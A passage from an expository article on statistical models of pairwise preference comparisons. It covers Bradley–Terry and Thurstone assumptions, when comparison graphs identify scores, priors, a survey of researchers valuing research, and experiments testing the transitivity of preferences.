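| 2 | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 99.96% |

At four steps, the weaker option wins about one comparison in 257 under Bradley–Terry and about one in 2,600 under Thurstone. An option that wins 99.9 per cent of the time is about 5 steps ahead under Bradley–Terry but only 3.7 under Thurstone. Stern's answer is reassuring for predicting ordinary choices, but not for measuring how much better the best option is than the worst.

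Even perfect knowledge of the curve would not determine the utilities, because different error distributions can produce exactly the same curve. *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) describes such models as formally equivalent, meaning that no choice experiment of the relevant type can distinguish them. For example, Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model also follows if each option's momentary utility has an exponential distribution, in which fluctuations grow in proportion to the average. The probability of choosing A is then A's average divided by the sum of the two options' averages.

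If the utilities of A, B and C are drawn from exponential distributions with means of 16, 4 and 1, A beats B in 16/20 of comparisons, B beats C in 4/5, and A beats C in 16/17. Utilities of 2.77, 1.39 and 0 with Gumbel noise produce the same frequencies. On the Gumbel scale, an even chance of A or C is worth as much as a certain B, but on the exponential scale it is worth 8.5, more than twice as much as B. No number of pairwise comparisons between A, B and C can show which scale is right. A researcher who reports 2.77, 1.39 and 0 has assumed that the noise is equally large for good and bad options.

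### When the favourite loses most of the time

So far, a wrong assumption about noise has distorted the distances between options but left their order alone. It can also reverse the order.

Suppose a diner is choosing between a familiar restaurant and a new one. On 60 per cent of evenings the new one would be slightly worse, by 1 unit, and on 40 per cent it would be much better, by 3 units. Its average advantage is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 3, or +0.6, so someone who had to book the same restaurant every evening for a year would do better, on average, with the new one. But if asked each evening which they would prefer, the diner would choose the new restaurant only 40 per cent of the time. From these answers, the Bradley–Terry model puts it 0.41 units behind and the Thurstone model 0.25 units behind. More answers would only make us more confident of the wrong order.

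The reversal happens because a choice frequency shows only whether the momentary difference is usually positive, which depends on its median, while the average also depends on the size of the differences. Both standard models avoid this problem by assumption. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* defines the whole class of linear models using a noise curve symmetric about zero, which makes the median and average of the momentary difference equal.

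Independent errors can cause a reversal only if the two options' errors have different distributions, as when one restaurant is predictable and the other is usually ordinary but occasionally superb. This may be common when people choose between something familiar and something new. Skew alone isn't enough. The Gumbel distribution is skewed, but the difference between two independent draws from it is symmetric, because either draw is equally likely to be the larger by any given amount. A symmetric model fits a 40–60 split perfectly well, so the comparisons alone don't show that a reversal has occurred.

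### What the fit returns when the model is false

A fitting program will usually produce scores even if no utilities with logistic noise could have generated the answers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those scores mean. For each pair, there is some true probability p that A wins, whatever process produces it, and the model predicts some probability q. The fit minimises the average, over all the comparisons in the data, of

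p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if q equals p. With unlimited data, the program therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the truth by this measure, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often it came up.

The choice of questions can therefore determine the ranking. Suppose a respondent picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, but C over A 60 per cent of the time. Someone could answer like this by attending to a different feature in each pair, as with the boxes of Christmas ornaments. The table gives the Bradley–Terry predictions after unlimited answers, first with all three pairs equally common and then with A and C compared ten times as often as the other two pairs.

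| Pair | True frequency | Pairs equally common | A–C ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| B over C | 80% | 57% | 47% |
| A over C | 40% | 63% | 43% |

For the same respondent, the first fit ranks the options A, B, C and the second ranks them C, B, A. Neither ranking is an estimation error that more data would correct. The second even ranks B above A, although A beats B in four out of five comparisons.

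Pukdee and colleagues also tested their result on simulated data. They built two sets of preferences over 16 items with the same closest Bradley–Terry scores, but only one set followed the Bradley–Terry model. They fitted a small neural network to between 128 and 131,072 comparisons from each set, and the fitted scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the others. Checking only whether the scores had settled would not have revealed this larger error.

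Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly if and only if we can give every option a positive number h such that, for every pair A and B that respondents compared, the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B). The utility is then the logarithm of h. If the model holds and respondents compared all three pairs among A, B and C, the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C must equal the odds of A beating C. In the example above, the first two odds multiply to 16 but the odds of A beating C are only 2/3, so the model does not hold exactly.

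They also connect this condition to how people assemble the data. If the winner and loser in each comparison are drawn independently from two different sources, the Bradley–Terry model holds. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in the source of winners and its probability in the source of losers. Suppose a developer labels every answer from a strong language model as preferred to every answer from a weak one. The strong model gives answer A 40 per cent of the time and answer B 10 per cent, and the weak model does the opposite. A then beats B 16 times as often as B beats A, and the scores are ln 4 for A and −ln 4 for B. The Bradley–Terry model fits exactly, although nobody has compared the two answers. Its scores measure how typical each answer is of the strong model, which is a measure of quality only if the strong model's typical answers are better.

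Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the model to hold. If the model holds, some independent pair of sources would give the same choice probabilities, but the actual data may have arisen in another way. Still, Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating a strong dependence between winners and losers as a warning sign, for example when someone produces each preferred answer by editing the rejected one. They acknowledge that independence may be hard to test in data as complex as text.

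## Which comparisons are needed before the scores are unique?

A survey of 15 items has 105 possible pairs, and few respondents will compare them all. Whether the answers still give every item a unique score depends mostly on which pairs the researcher leaves out. In a comparison graph, each item is a point, and a line joins any two items that someone has compared. The graph is connected if we can follow the lines from any item to any other, directly or through other items. If it isn't connected, we can't rank all the items together, as Fang, Han and colleagues point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (2026).

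### Graded comparisons

Suppose a respondent says that A is 10 times as valuable as B and that C is 5 times as valuable as D, and nothing else. If we set D at 1, then C is 5, but B can be any positive number, with A ten times that number. If B is 0.01, C is the most valuable of the four, but if B is 100, A is worth 200 times as much as C. One more answer that links the two pairs, such as "B is twice as valuable as C", would determine all four scores by setting B at 10 and A at 100.

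In general, once we fix one item's value at 1, the other values are unique exactly when the graph is connected. If it is connected, some path leads from the fixed item to every other item, and multiplying the answers along the path gives that item's value. If the graph falls into separate parts, we can multiply all the values in a part that doesn't contain the fixed item by any positive number. No answer changes, because every answer is a ratio between two items in the same part. This argument assumes that all the values are positive and that the respondent has a natural zero in mind. If the answers are differences, such as "$20 better", the same argument works with addition.

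We need at least nine answers to connect ten items, and nine are enough if none of them compares two items that the others already connect. But a respondent could answer 36 questions, covering every pair among nine of the items, and leave the tenth item's value open. Answers that give the strength of a preference can also settle the order of items that nobody compared. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B, and who must therefore prefer B to C.

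When the answers contradict one another, we again look for the values that fit best. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss (2022) takes the logarithm of each answer, which turns ratios into differences, and fits the values by ordinary linear regression. The best fit is unique under the same condition. Moss proves this by counting the independent equations that the answers provide. Their number equals the number of items minus the number of separate parts in the graph. Fifteen items in one connected graph give 14 equations, exactly enough for the 14 values that remain after fixing one. If the graph is in two parts, there are only 13. Cycles and repeated questions don't reduce this number, so a researcher doesn't need to avoid them to keep the solution unique.

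### Wins and losses

When respondents say only which item is better, Bradley–Terry scores are finite if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Lester Ford gave this condition in 1957, and it is stricter than requiring a connected graph.

*MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) describes two ways the comparisons can fail to determine unique, finite scores. Suppose the items are split into two groups. If nobody has compared an item in one group with an item in the other, we can't tell how the two groups' scores relate. If one group has won every comparison with the other, adding the same amount to all of its scores makes those wins more probable. It doesn't affect the probabilities of results within each group, which depend only on score differences. We can always improve the fit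 by adding more, so no finite scores fit best.

To check the condition, we can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Ford's condition holds if we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. It can fail even if every item has won and lost. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D, E and F form a similar circle. Suppose also that A beats D, B beats E and C beats F. The graph is connected and every item has a win and a loss, but no arrow leads from the second circle back to the first. The fitted gap between the circles is therefore infinite, although the scores within each circle are finite and equal. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a graph procedure for analysing such data completely even when some of the estimates don't exist.

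A perfectly consistent respondent can never meet Ford's condition, because their favourite item never loses. If someone always prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the gaps between the three drinks' scores would be infinite. The Bradley–Terry model can measure these gaps only if the respondent sometimes goes against their usual preference.

With unlimited data, however, a connected graph is enough if the model is right. Under the model, every item has some chance of beating any other, so each item in a pair will eventually win if respondents keep comparing them. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, note that, for a fixed number of items, the fitted scores approach the true ones if the graph is connected and the number of comparisons on every line keeps growing. A connected graph therefore identifies the scores, in the sense defined earlier,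 while Ford's condition determines whether a particular set of answers has a unique best fit. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) finds that the same condition applies whether the researcher sets one item's score to zero or the average score to zero.

Researchers can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) emphasises. Beforehand, they can only calculate how likely the results are to satisfy it. If the true scores of two items differ by 1, the better item wins all of 10 comparisons about 4 per cent of the time. If the scores differ by 4, it does so about 83 per cent of the time, and researchers would need about 165 comparisons to reduce the chance of it winning them all to 5 per cent.

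Some researchers remove items until the condition holds. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, dropped three of 66 wild vervet monkeys before analysing encounters between the rest. For a year of international football matches, Newman kept only the largest group of teams that satisfied the condition. The remaining items then have finite scores, but a team that won every match would be removed, and it may be the team that people most want to know about.

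### What a prior adds to a 3–0 record

Suppose A beat B in all three of their comparisons. If A wins each comparison with probability p, the probability of this record is p³. That probability is 0.86 with a score gap of 3, 0.98 with a gap of 5 and 0.9999 with a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so the estimated gap is infinite.

Many programs avoid this by combining the data with a prior, which is a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before anyone saw the results. For two items, Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, considers priors whose density is proportional to (p(1 − p))^(α − 1). Setting α to 1 makes all values of p equally plausible, which is the uniform prior. Setting it to 1/2 gives the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice that puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. After w wins and l losses, the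 most probable score gap is

ln((w + α) / (l + α))

The prior therefore has the same effect as adding α imaginary wins and α imaginary losses. A record of 3–0 becomes 4–1 under the uniform prior and 3.5–0.5 under the Jeffreys prior. The table compares the 3–0 record with two longer ones.

| Record | Uniform prior: odds and gap | Jeffreys prior: odds and gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 4 to 1, 1.39 | 7 to 1, 1.95 |
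| 300–0 | 301 to 1, 5.71 | 601 to 1, 6.40 |
| 225–75 | 2.97 to 1, 1.09 | 2.99 to 1, 1.09 |

With 225 wins and 75 losses, the prior hardly matters. With 300 wins and no losses, the odds under the two priors differ more than they did after three wins, because there are no real losses to outweigh the imaginary ones. The 3–0 record puts A ahead, but the prior determines by how much. A researcher who chose α = 0.03 would report odds of about 100 to 1 from that record, while one who chose α = 10 would report 1.3 to 1.

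General principles don't determine which prior to use. Whelan tested several priors against four requirements, including that all teams are treated alike and that adding a team that plays no games changes nothing. Two families met all four, but both have a parameter for how widely the scores are likely to vary, which the researcher still has to choose.

When there are many items, Newman suggests giving each one an imaginary win and an imaginary loss against an opponent with a score of zero. For the 3–0 record, this gives odds of about 6 to 1. The uniform prior instead adds one win and one loss between A and B, which gives odds of 4 to 1.

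Newman's method always produces finite scores because the imaginary opponent links all the items, so it also ranks items from separate parts of a disconnected graph. The equations imply that the items in each part have, on average, exactly a 50 per cent chance of beating the imaginary opponent. Suppose one set of judges compares Nobel lectures with one another and another set compares school essays. The two groups will come out equally good on average, although nobody has compared a lecture with an essay. The output doesn't show that the relative placement of the two groups came entirely from the prior.

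### Chains, stars and bottlenecks

Even when the scores are unique, some comparison graphs give much more precise estimates than others. If a respondent compares A with B, B with C and C with D, the estimated gap between A and D is the sum of the three answers, including their errors. For graded answers whose errors on the logarithmic scale are independent and have equal variance, this estimate has three times the variance of a single answer. A chain of nine comparisons has nine times the variance and therefore three times the standard error.

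Most graphs have several paths between two items, which can be combined like the paths in an electrical circuit. If each comparison is a wire with a resistance of one ohm, the variance of the estimated gap between two items is the variance of one answer multiplied by the resistance between them. Resistances add along a single path, and extra paths between two items reduce the total.

Suppose we have ten items and can collect 315 graded comparisons. We could compare only neighbours in a chain, or compare every item with a single reference item (a star). We could also compare all pairs within two groups of five and one pair between the groups (a "barbell"), or compare every pair. The table shows the standard error for the least precisely estimated pair, as a multiple of the error in a single answer.

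| Graph | Comparisons of each linked pair | Largest standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 35 | 0.51 |
| Barbell | 15 | 0.35 |
| Star | 35 | 0.24 |
| Every pair | 7 | 0.17 |

The chain would need nine times as many comparisons, or 2,835, to match the precision of comparing every pair. In the barbell, we can learn how the two groups relate only from the 15 comparisons of one pair.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved similar results for a class of win-or-lose models that includes Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. With d items and n comparisons, the total squared error of the scores grows in proportion to d²/n for the star and for the complete graph, which compares every pair. For the chain and the barbell, it grows at least as fast as d³/n in the worst case. In simulations with the Thurstone model, the errors were also largest on the chain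 and the barbell and smallest on the star and the complete graph.

A recommended design for large surveys is an "expander", a graph in which each item is compared with only a few partners but no large group is linked to the rest by just a few comparisons. Comparing every pair of 1,000 items takes 499,500 comparisons, while giving each item ten partners takes 5,000. If the partners are well spread out, the error still grows only in proportion to d²/n.

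*Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2019) shows that the circuit analogy also applies to the Bradley–Terry model. With enough comparisons of each linked pair, the relative error grows with the square root of the graph's resistance, and no method can do much better. Han and colleagues give a separate limit on the error for each pair of items, which combines the resistance between the two items with a term that depends on how well connected the whole graph is. Unlike some earlier results, theirs holds even when some items have far more comparisons than others.

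Long paths do have one advantage when the answers are wins and losses. If two items differ by 6 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the weaker one wins about one comparison in 400, so most direct comparisons give very little information about the size of the gap. Suppose two other items divide the gap into three steps of 2 points. If we spread the same large number of comparisons evenly over the three steps, the variance of the estimated gap is about a fifth as large, because each step is much easier to measure, even though the errors add up.

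A comparison graph can also become less connected after a survey has started. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to its website to vote between two models' answers. When it retires a model, that model stops collecting votes against newer ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) warns that this can leave the graph sparse or even disconnected. In a simulation, four of the models were ranked incorrectly when pairings were restricted, whereas a dense graph reproduced the reference ranking exactly.

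### Six researchers and 15 pieces of research

A small experiment with graded comparisons shows how much the answers can contradict one another when the graph is connected. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, to value 15 pieces of research. The items ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. An app showed the researchers two items at a time and asked how many times as valuable the first was as the second. Each researcher took one to two hours.

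The app chose the pairs by merge sort, which splits a list into small parts, sorts each part, and then merges the parts by repeatedly comparing the best remaining item in one with the best remaining item in another. Merge sort never compares a pair whose order already follows from earlier answers, so a researcher could not rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The lack of such cycles in the data is therefore no evidence that the researchers were consistent. They could still contradict themselves about how much more valuable one item was than another. With win-or-lose answers, the same procedure would also guarantee that Ford's condition failed.

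Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech both gave inconsistent answers. Yagudin valued item M at twice item L, L at 100 times K, and K at twice J, which implies that M is worth 400 times as much as J. But when the app asked Yagudin to compare M and J directly, the answer was 33. Leech's answers gave a ratio of either 10 or 50,000 between two items, depending on how Sempere calculated it.

The six researchers ranked the items in fairly similar orders but disagreed about how much more valuable some were than others. Fin Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, which makes the best item about 126,000 times as valuable as the worst. Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

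Sempere obtained these values by fixing one paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, at 1. For each other item, Sempere found every path to that paper on which the values always rose or always fell, multiplied the answers along each path, and took the geometric mean of the products. This gives a long path as much weight as a direct answer, although a long path contains more errors. If we had only Yagudin's four answers, the method would value M at about 115 times J, the geometric mean of the direct answer, 33, and the product along the three-step path, 400. Regression gives the direct answer three times the weight of the path, because the direct answer has a third of the variance, and the resulting estimate is about 62.

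Moss applied regression to all the answers. Leech had given 36 answers, and 14 would have been enough to fix the values, so the other 22 show how far the answers disagree. With the regression, Leech's highest and lowest values are about 9 orders of magnitude apart instead of 12.6. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Shannon's text runs from about 135 to 150,000 times the value of the reference paper.

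This interval is wide more because Leech's individual answers are imprecise than because of the graph. Its width implies a standard error of about 1.7 on the natural logarithmic scale, whereas a single answer from Leech has a residual standard deviation of 2.22, so the estimate is already more precise than one direct comparison would be. The table gives the residual standard deviation for each researcher, and the last column converts it into the factor by which an answer is wrong when it is off by one standard deviation.

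| Researcher | Residual standard deviation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Jaime Sevilla | 0.86 | 2.4 |
| Misha Yagudin | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Linch Zhang | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Ozzie Gooen | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Fin Moorhouse | 1.04 | 2.8 |
| Gavin Leech | 2.22 | 9.2 |

Sempere had described Leech as generally consistent, because Leech had made a point of answering consistently. Moss traced the high figure to a few extreme answers. The figure falls to 0.87 without four of the 36 answers, about the same as for most of the others. Moss therefore recommends robust regression, which gives less weight to outliers.

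Moss measured agreement between the researchers with a coefficient that equals 1 if they all assign the same values. It was about 0.70 overall, and for individual pairs it ranged from 0.40 for Leech and Moorhouse to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin.

### Noise or missing opinions?

Sempere had hoped to use the pooled values as a unit for measuring research, which forecasters could apply to new projects. The results made that seem premature. Pooling might cancel out the noise in each person's judgment, but Sempere also considered that the researchers' opinions might be too undeveloped for averaging to help. Sempere proposed that participants first revise their answers until they were more consistent, before discussing and combining them.

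Moss was impressed by how well the researchers agreed but gave the opposite advice about consistency, which was to judge each pair afresh and let the regression handle any contradictions. People who try to be consistent have to remember or look up their earlier answers, so their later answers depend on those and contain less new information. On this view there is also no reason to use a sorting method that prevents cycles.

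Yagudin's contradiction looks less serious on Moss's figures. The comparison of 400 with 33 involves four answers, so if their errors are independent, the discrepancy on the logarithmic scale has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.87, or 1.74. The observed discrepancy is ln(400/33), or about 2.5. Noise of this size would produce a discrepancy at least that large about 15 per cent of the time, and Sempere chose this example because it was striking.

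The agreement of 0.70 supports Moss's view less than it seems to. The coefficient compares how much researchers differ with how much items differ, and these items ranged from a forum comment to the founding text of information theory. The coefficient could be high even if researchers agreed only on which items were trivial and which were very important. They might agree much less when comparing 15 ordinary papers, which is closer to what research funders have to do.

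Pooling also leaves much uncertainty. When Moss combined all six researchers' answers in one model, the interval for Shannon's text still ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference paper, and Moss doubted even this range. The calculation assumes that each researcher has a stable set of values and that each answer differs randomly from those values. Regression would return values and intervals even if a researcher had no such values and made up a number for each pair.

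Some errors were probably not random either. Several participants told Sempere they weren't sure what "value" meant. It could mean everything that followed from a piece of research, or only what wouldn't have happened without it. The difference is large for Shannon's text if someone else would soon have developed information theory. Two researchers who each kept to a different meaning could both give perfectly consistent answers, but the average of their values would not be correct under either meaning.

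## How can one test whether any utility function fits the answers?

Suppose a respondent always gives the same answer to the same question and never declares a tie. A utility function then fits the answers exactly when they contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. We saw earlier that a cycle rules out a utility function. If there is no cycle, we can construct a utility function by starting at any option, moving to one that beat it, then to one that beat that one, and so on. We never return to an option we have already visited, so we eventually reach one that nothing beat. We give it the highest number, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. Every winner ends up with a higher number than the option it beat, even if the respondent skipped some pairs.

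If the respondent compared every pair, we only need to check groups of three for cycles. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that in that case every longer cycle contains a cycle of three. Suppose A beat B, B beat C, C beat D and D beat A. If C also beat A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beat C, A, C and D form one. When the respondent has skipped pairs, a cycle of four can exist without any cycle of three.

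### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed measuring inconsistency by the number of three-option cycles, or circular triads. If the respondent compared every pair of n options, and a stands for the number of wins of each option, the number of circular triads is

d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ a²

The formula works because, in any group of three that isn't circular, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with *a* wins beats both of the others in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 groups. Adding these counts over all options and subtracting the sum from the total number of groups gives the number of circular ones.

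With five options, the first term is 5 × 4 × 9/12, or 15. A respondent who consistently ranks them A, B, C, D, E gives them 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The squares add up to 30, and half of that is 15, so d is 15 − 15 = 0. If the same respondent picks E over A but answers everything else as before, the wins become 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The squares then add up to 24, so d is 15 − 12 = 3. The three circular triads each contain A, E and one of the other options.

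Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of d to its largest possible value. For five options that value is 5, so this respondent's coefficient is 0.4. Random answers would produce 2.5 circular triads on average, so a single slip in ten answers can score worse than guessing. Picking C over A instead would have produced only one circular triad, and picking B over A would have produced none and only changed the ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives an extreme example with 102 options, in which reversing one answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on which answer is reversed.

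Allowing ties creates more ways to be inconsistent, such as rating A equal to B and B equal to C but preferring A to C. According to *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017), four options can produce at most two inconsistent triads without ties and four with them. The coefficient remains popular because it doesn't require a known correct ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses it for this reason to check rankings by language models.

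### Transitivity for choices that vary

A respondent who picks A over B on only 16 of 20 occasions will sometimes produce a cycle by chance. Researchers therefore test conditions on choice probabilities. Suppose a respondent picks A over B with probability 80 per cent and B over C with probability 70 per cent. The table shows what different conditions require for the probability of picking A over C.

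| Condition | Rule | Probability of A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least one half | 50% or more |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least the smaller of the other two | 70% or more |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least the larger of the other two | 80% or more |
| Bradley–Terry model | Odds multiply | 90.3% exactly |

The three rules apply whenever the respondent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. Biologists also use them for animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, for example, applies them to worms choosing between odours.

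The Bradley–Terry model implies all three. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, and a larger gap means a higher probability. The same argument applies to the Thurstone model with independent, equally large errors.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity therefore rules out the Bradley–Terry model but not a utility function. The traveller described earlier picks a week in Rome with free breakfast over the same week without it 98 per cent of the time, because the two options share most of their random errors. If a week in Paris has the same utility as the Rome week without breakfast, and its errors are the same size but independent of Rome's, the traveller splits evenly between those two and picks Rome with breakfast over Paris about 61 per cent of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity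 would require that last figure to be at least 98 per cent, yet a single utility function with normally distributed errors produces all three figures.

Weak stochastic transitivity is the closest equivalent of a test for cycles. It requires that a respondent who picks A over B more than half the time, and B over C more than half the time, also picks A over C more than half the time.

### Tversky's gambles

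Several experiments in the 1950s and early 1960s found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, argued that researchers were unlikely to find any unless they designed the options to produce them. He used five gambles, each paying a sum of money with some probability and nothing otherwise.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payoff | Expected value |
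|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky's cards showed the payoffs as numbers but the chances only as black sectors on a disc, so neighbouring chances were hard to tell apart. Tversky expected some people to pick the higher payoff when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were far apart, a rule he called a lexicographic semiorder. These people would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

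Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session. Tversky kept the eight who preferred e to a but preferred the gamble with the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs. Over five weekly sessions, they made each of the ten possible comparisons 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. They had to pick one gamble each time, and at the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

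One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky found the violations statistically significant for five. In interviews afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive. One of them described the predicted rule accurately but doubted that it could produce a cycle.

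Because the students were chosen in advance, the experiment can't show how common such cycles are. Choosing them this way doesn't invalidate the test for each student, since the main sessions produced new data. The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when Tversky doubled the differences in the chance of winning.

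In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky again screened the participants, keeping 15 of 36. This time he matched the applicants' profiles to each student's apparent threshold for ignoring small differences in ability. About 31 per cent of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 20 per cent that Tversky expected if weak stochastic transitivity held.

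### A cycle without cyclic preferences

Regenwetter and colleagues challenged both the statistics and the interpretation of the gambles experiment. Tversky had compared how well the data fitted with and without requiring weak stochastic transitivity, and judged the difference against a chi-square distribution, which is wrong for a requirement made up of inequalities. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had redone the test in 1985 with a corrected distribution, and only one student's violation remained significant. Few of the hundreds of later papers that cited Tversky mentioned the correction.

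Even with perfect statistics, a violation of weak stochastic transitivity would be hard to interpret. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a supervisor who meets a student at whichever of two places is closer to that day's classroom. From nearest to farthest, the order is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays. If the student offers each pair equally often on each day, the supervisor picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, although the supervisor has a transitive ranking every day.

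They therefore tested whether any mixture of rankings could produce the choices. Whenever a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C. If A is above B in 90 per cent of the rankings in someone's mind, and B is above C in 90 per cent, both must hold in at least 80 per cent, so A must be above C at least that often. In general,

p(A over B) + p(B over C) − p(A over C) ≤ 1

This is the triangle inequality. The supervisor's probabilities just satisfy it, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 equals the upper limit of 1. Probabilities of 90, 90 and 70 per cent violate it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. For forced choices among up to five options, some mixture of rankings without ties fits the probabilities if and only if every such inequality holds.

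The student who chose a over e only 15 per cent of the time also chose a over d 45 per cent of the time and d over e 85 per cent of the time, so the inequality requires at least 30 per cent for a over e. With 20 choices per pair, however, the difference between 15 and 30 per cent is only three choices. This student's results violated six of the inequalities, but a test of all the inequalities together gave a p-value of 0.34, so chance could easily explain the violations. Only one of Tversky's eight students showed a significant violation.

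Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened people, updating the payoffs for inflation. They added a set of gambles with equal expected values and another with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Only two of the 54 sets of results (3.7 per cent) showed significant violations, both from the same person. We would expect 5 per cent from false alarms alone. Counting cycles would have been misleading. The two significant cases contained 29 and 46 circular triads, but 12 others contained more than 29, and six of those fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) made a similar objection to a study that used a descriptive index to identify people with cyclic preferences.

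### The replies

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak but argued that the triangle inequality can miss cycles. Suppose someone compares each pair among A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they reverse all three answers. Every round contains a cycle, yet overall they prefer A to B in 66 per cent of rounds, B to C in 66 per cent and A to C in 34 per cent. These frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality because 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1.

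Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing the combination of answers in each round. In the "true and error" model, a person has fixed preferences within a round but makes independent errors when reporting them. Asking each question twice per round reveals the error rate. If a person errs with probability e each time, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a difference in 32 per cent of rounds implies an error rate of 20 per cent. Nobody can apply this method to Tversky's data, because only the totals survive.

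Birnbaum then questioned Regenwetter and colleagues' assumption that a person's successive answers are independent. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) answered in *Reply* that the 2011 data passed an established test of independence and that Birnbaum's own tests had unknown false-alarm rates.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's gambles experiment and four replications using models in which people compare the gambles' chances and payoffs separately, which can produce cycles. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity had the strongest support for 41 of the 116 participants, or 35 per cent, even counting the 26 people whom the original researchers had screened out and never tested further. For 26 of the 41, the model also violated the triangle inequality, so no fixed mixture of rankings could produce its choice probabilities.

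They also used some of the participants' choices to predict others. The best-supported model violated weak stochastic transitivity for 20 of the 29 people they expected to violate it, but for only five of the 31 others. Random errors probably wouldn't produce such a difference, but a stable mixture of rankings could, because it would lead to the same violations each time. By conventional tests, models with and without cyclic preferences both fit the choices of four of Tversky's eight students. Twenty answers per pair are often too few to tell such explanations apart for one person, even when the results for the whole group suggest that some people have cyclic preferences.

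Other gambles may produce cycles more readily. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, each with equal chances. If we draw the prizes independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine combinations, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who prefers whichever lottery is more likely to pay more will therefore have cyclic preferences, although all three pay $5 on average. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preferences, even after they considered explanations based on random variation.

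### Splitting graded answers into two parts

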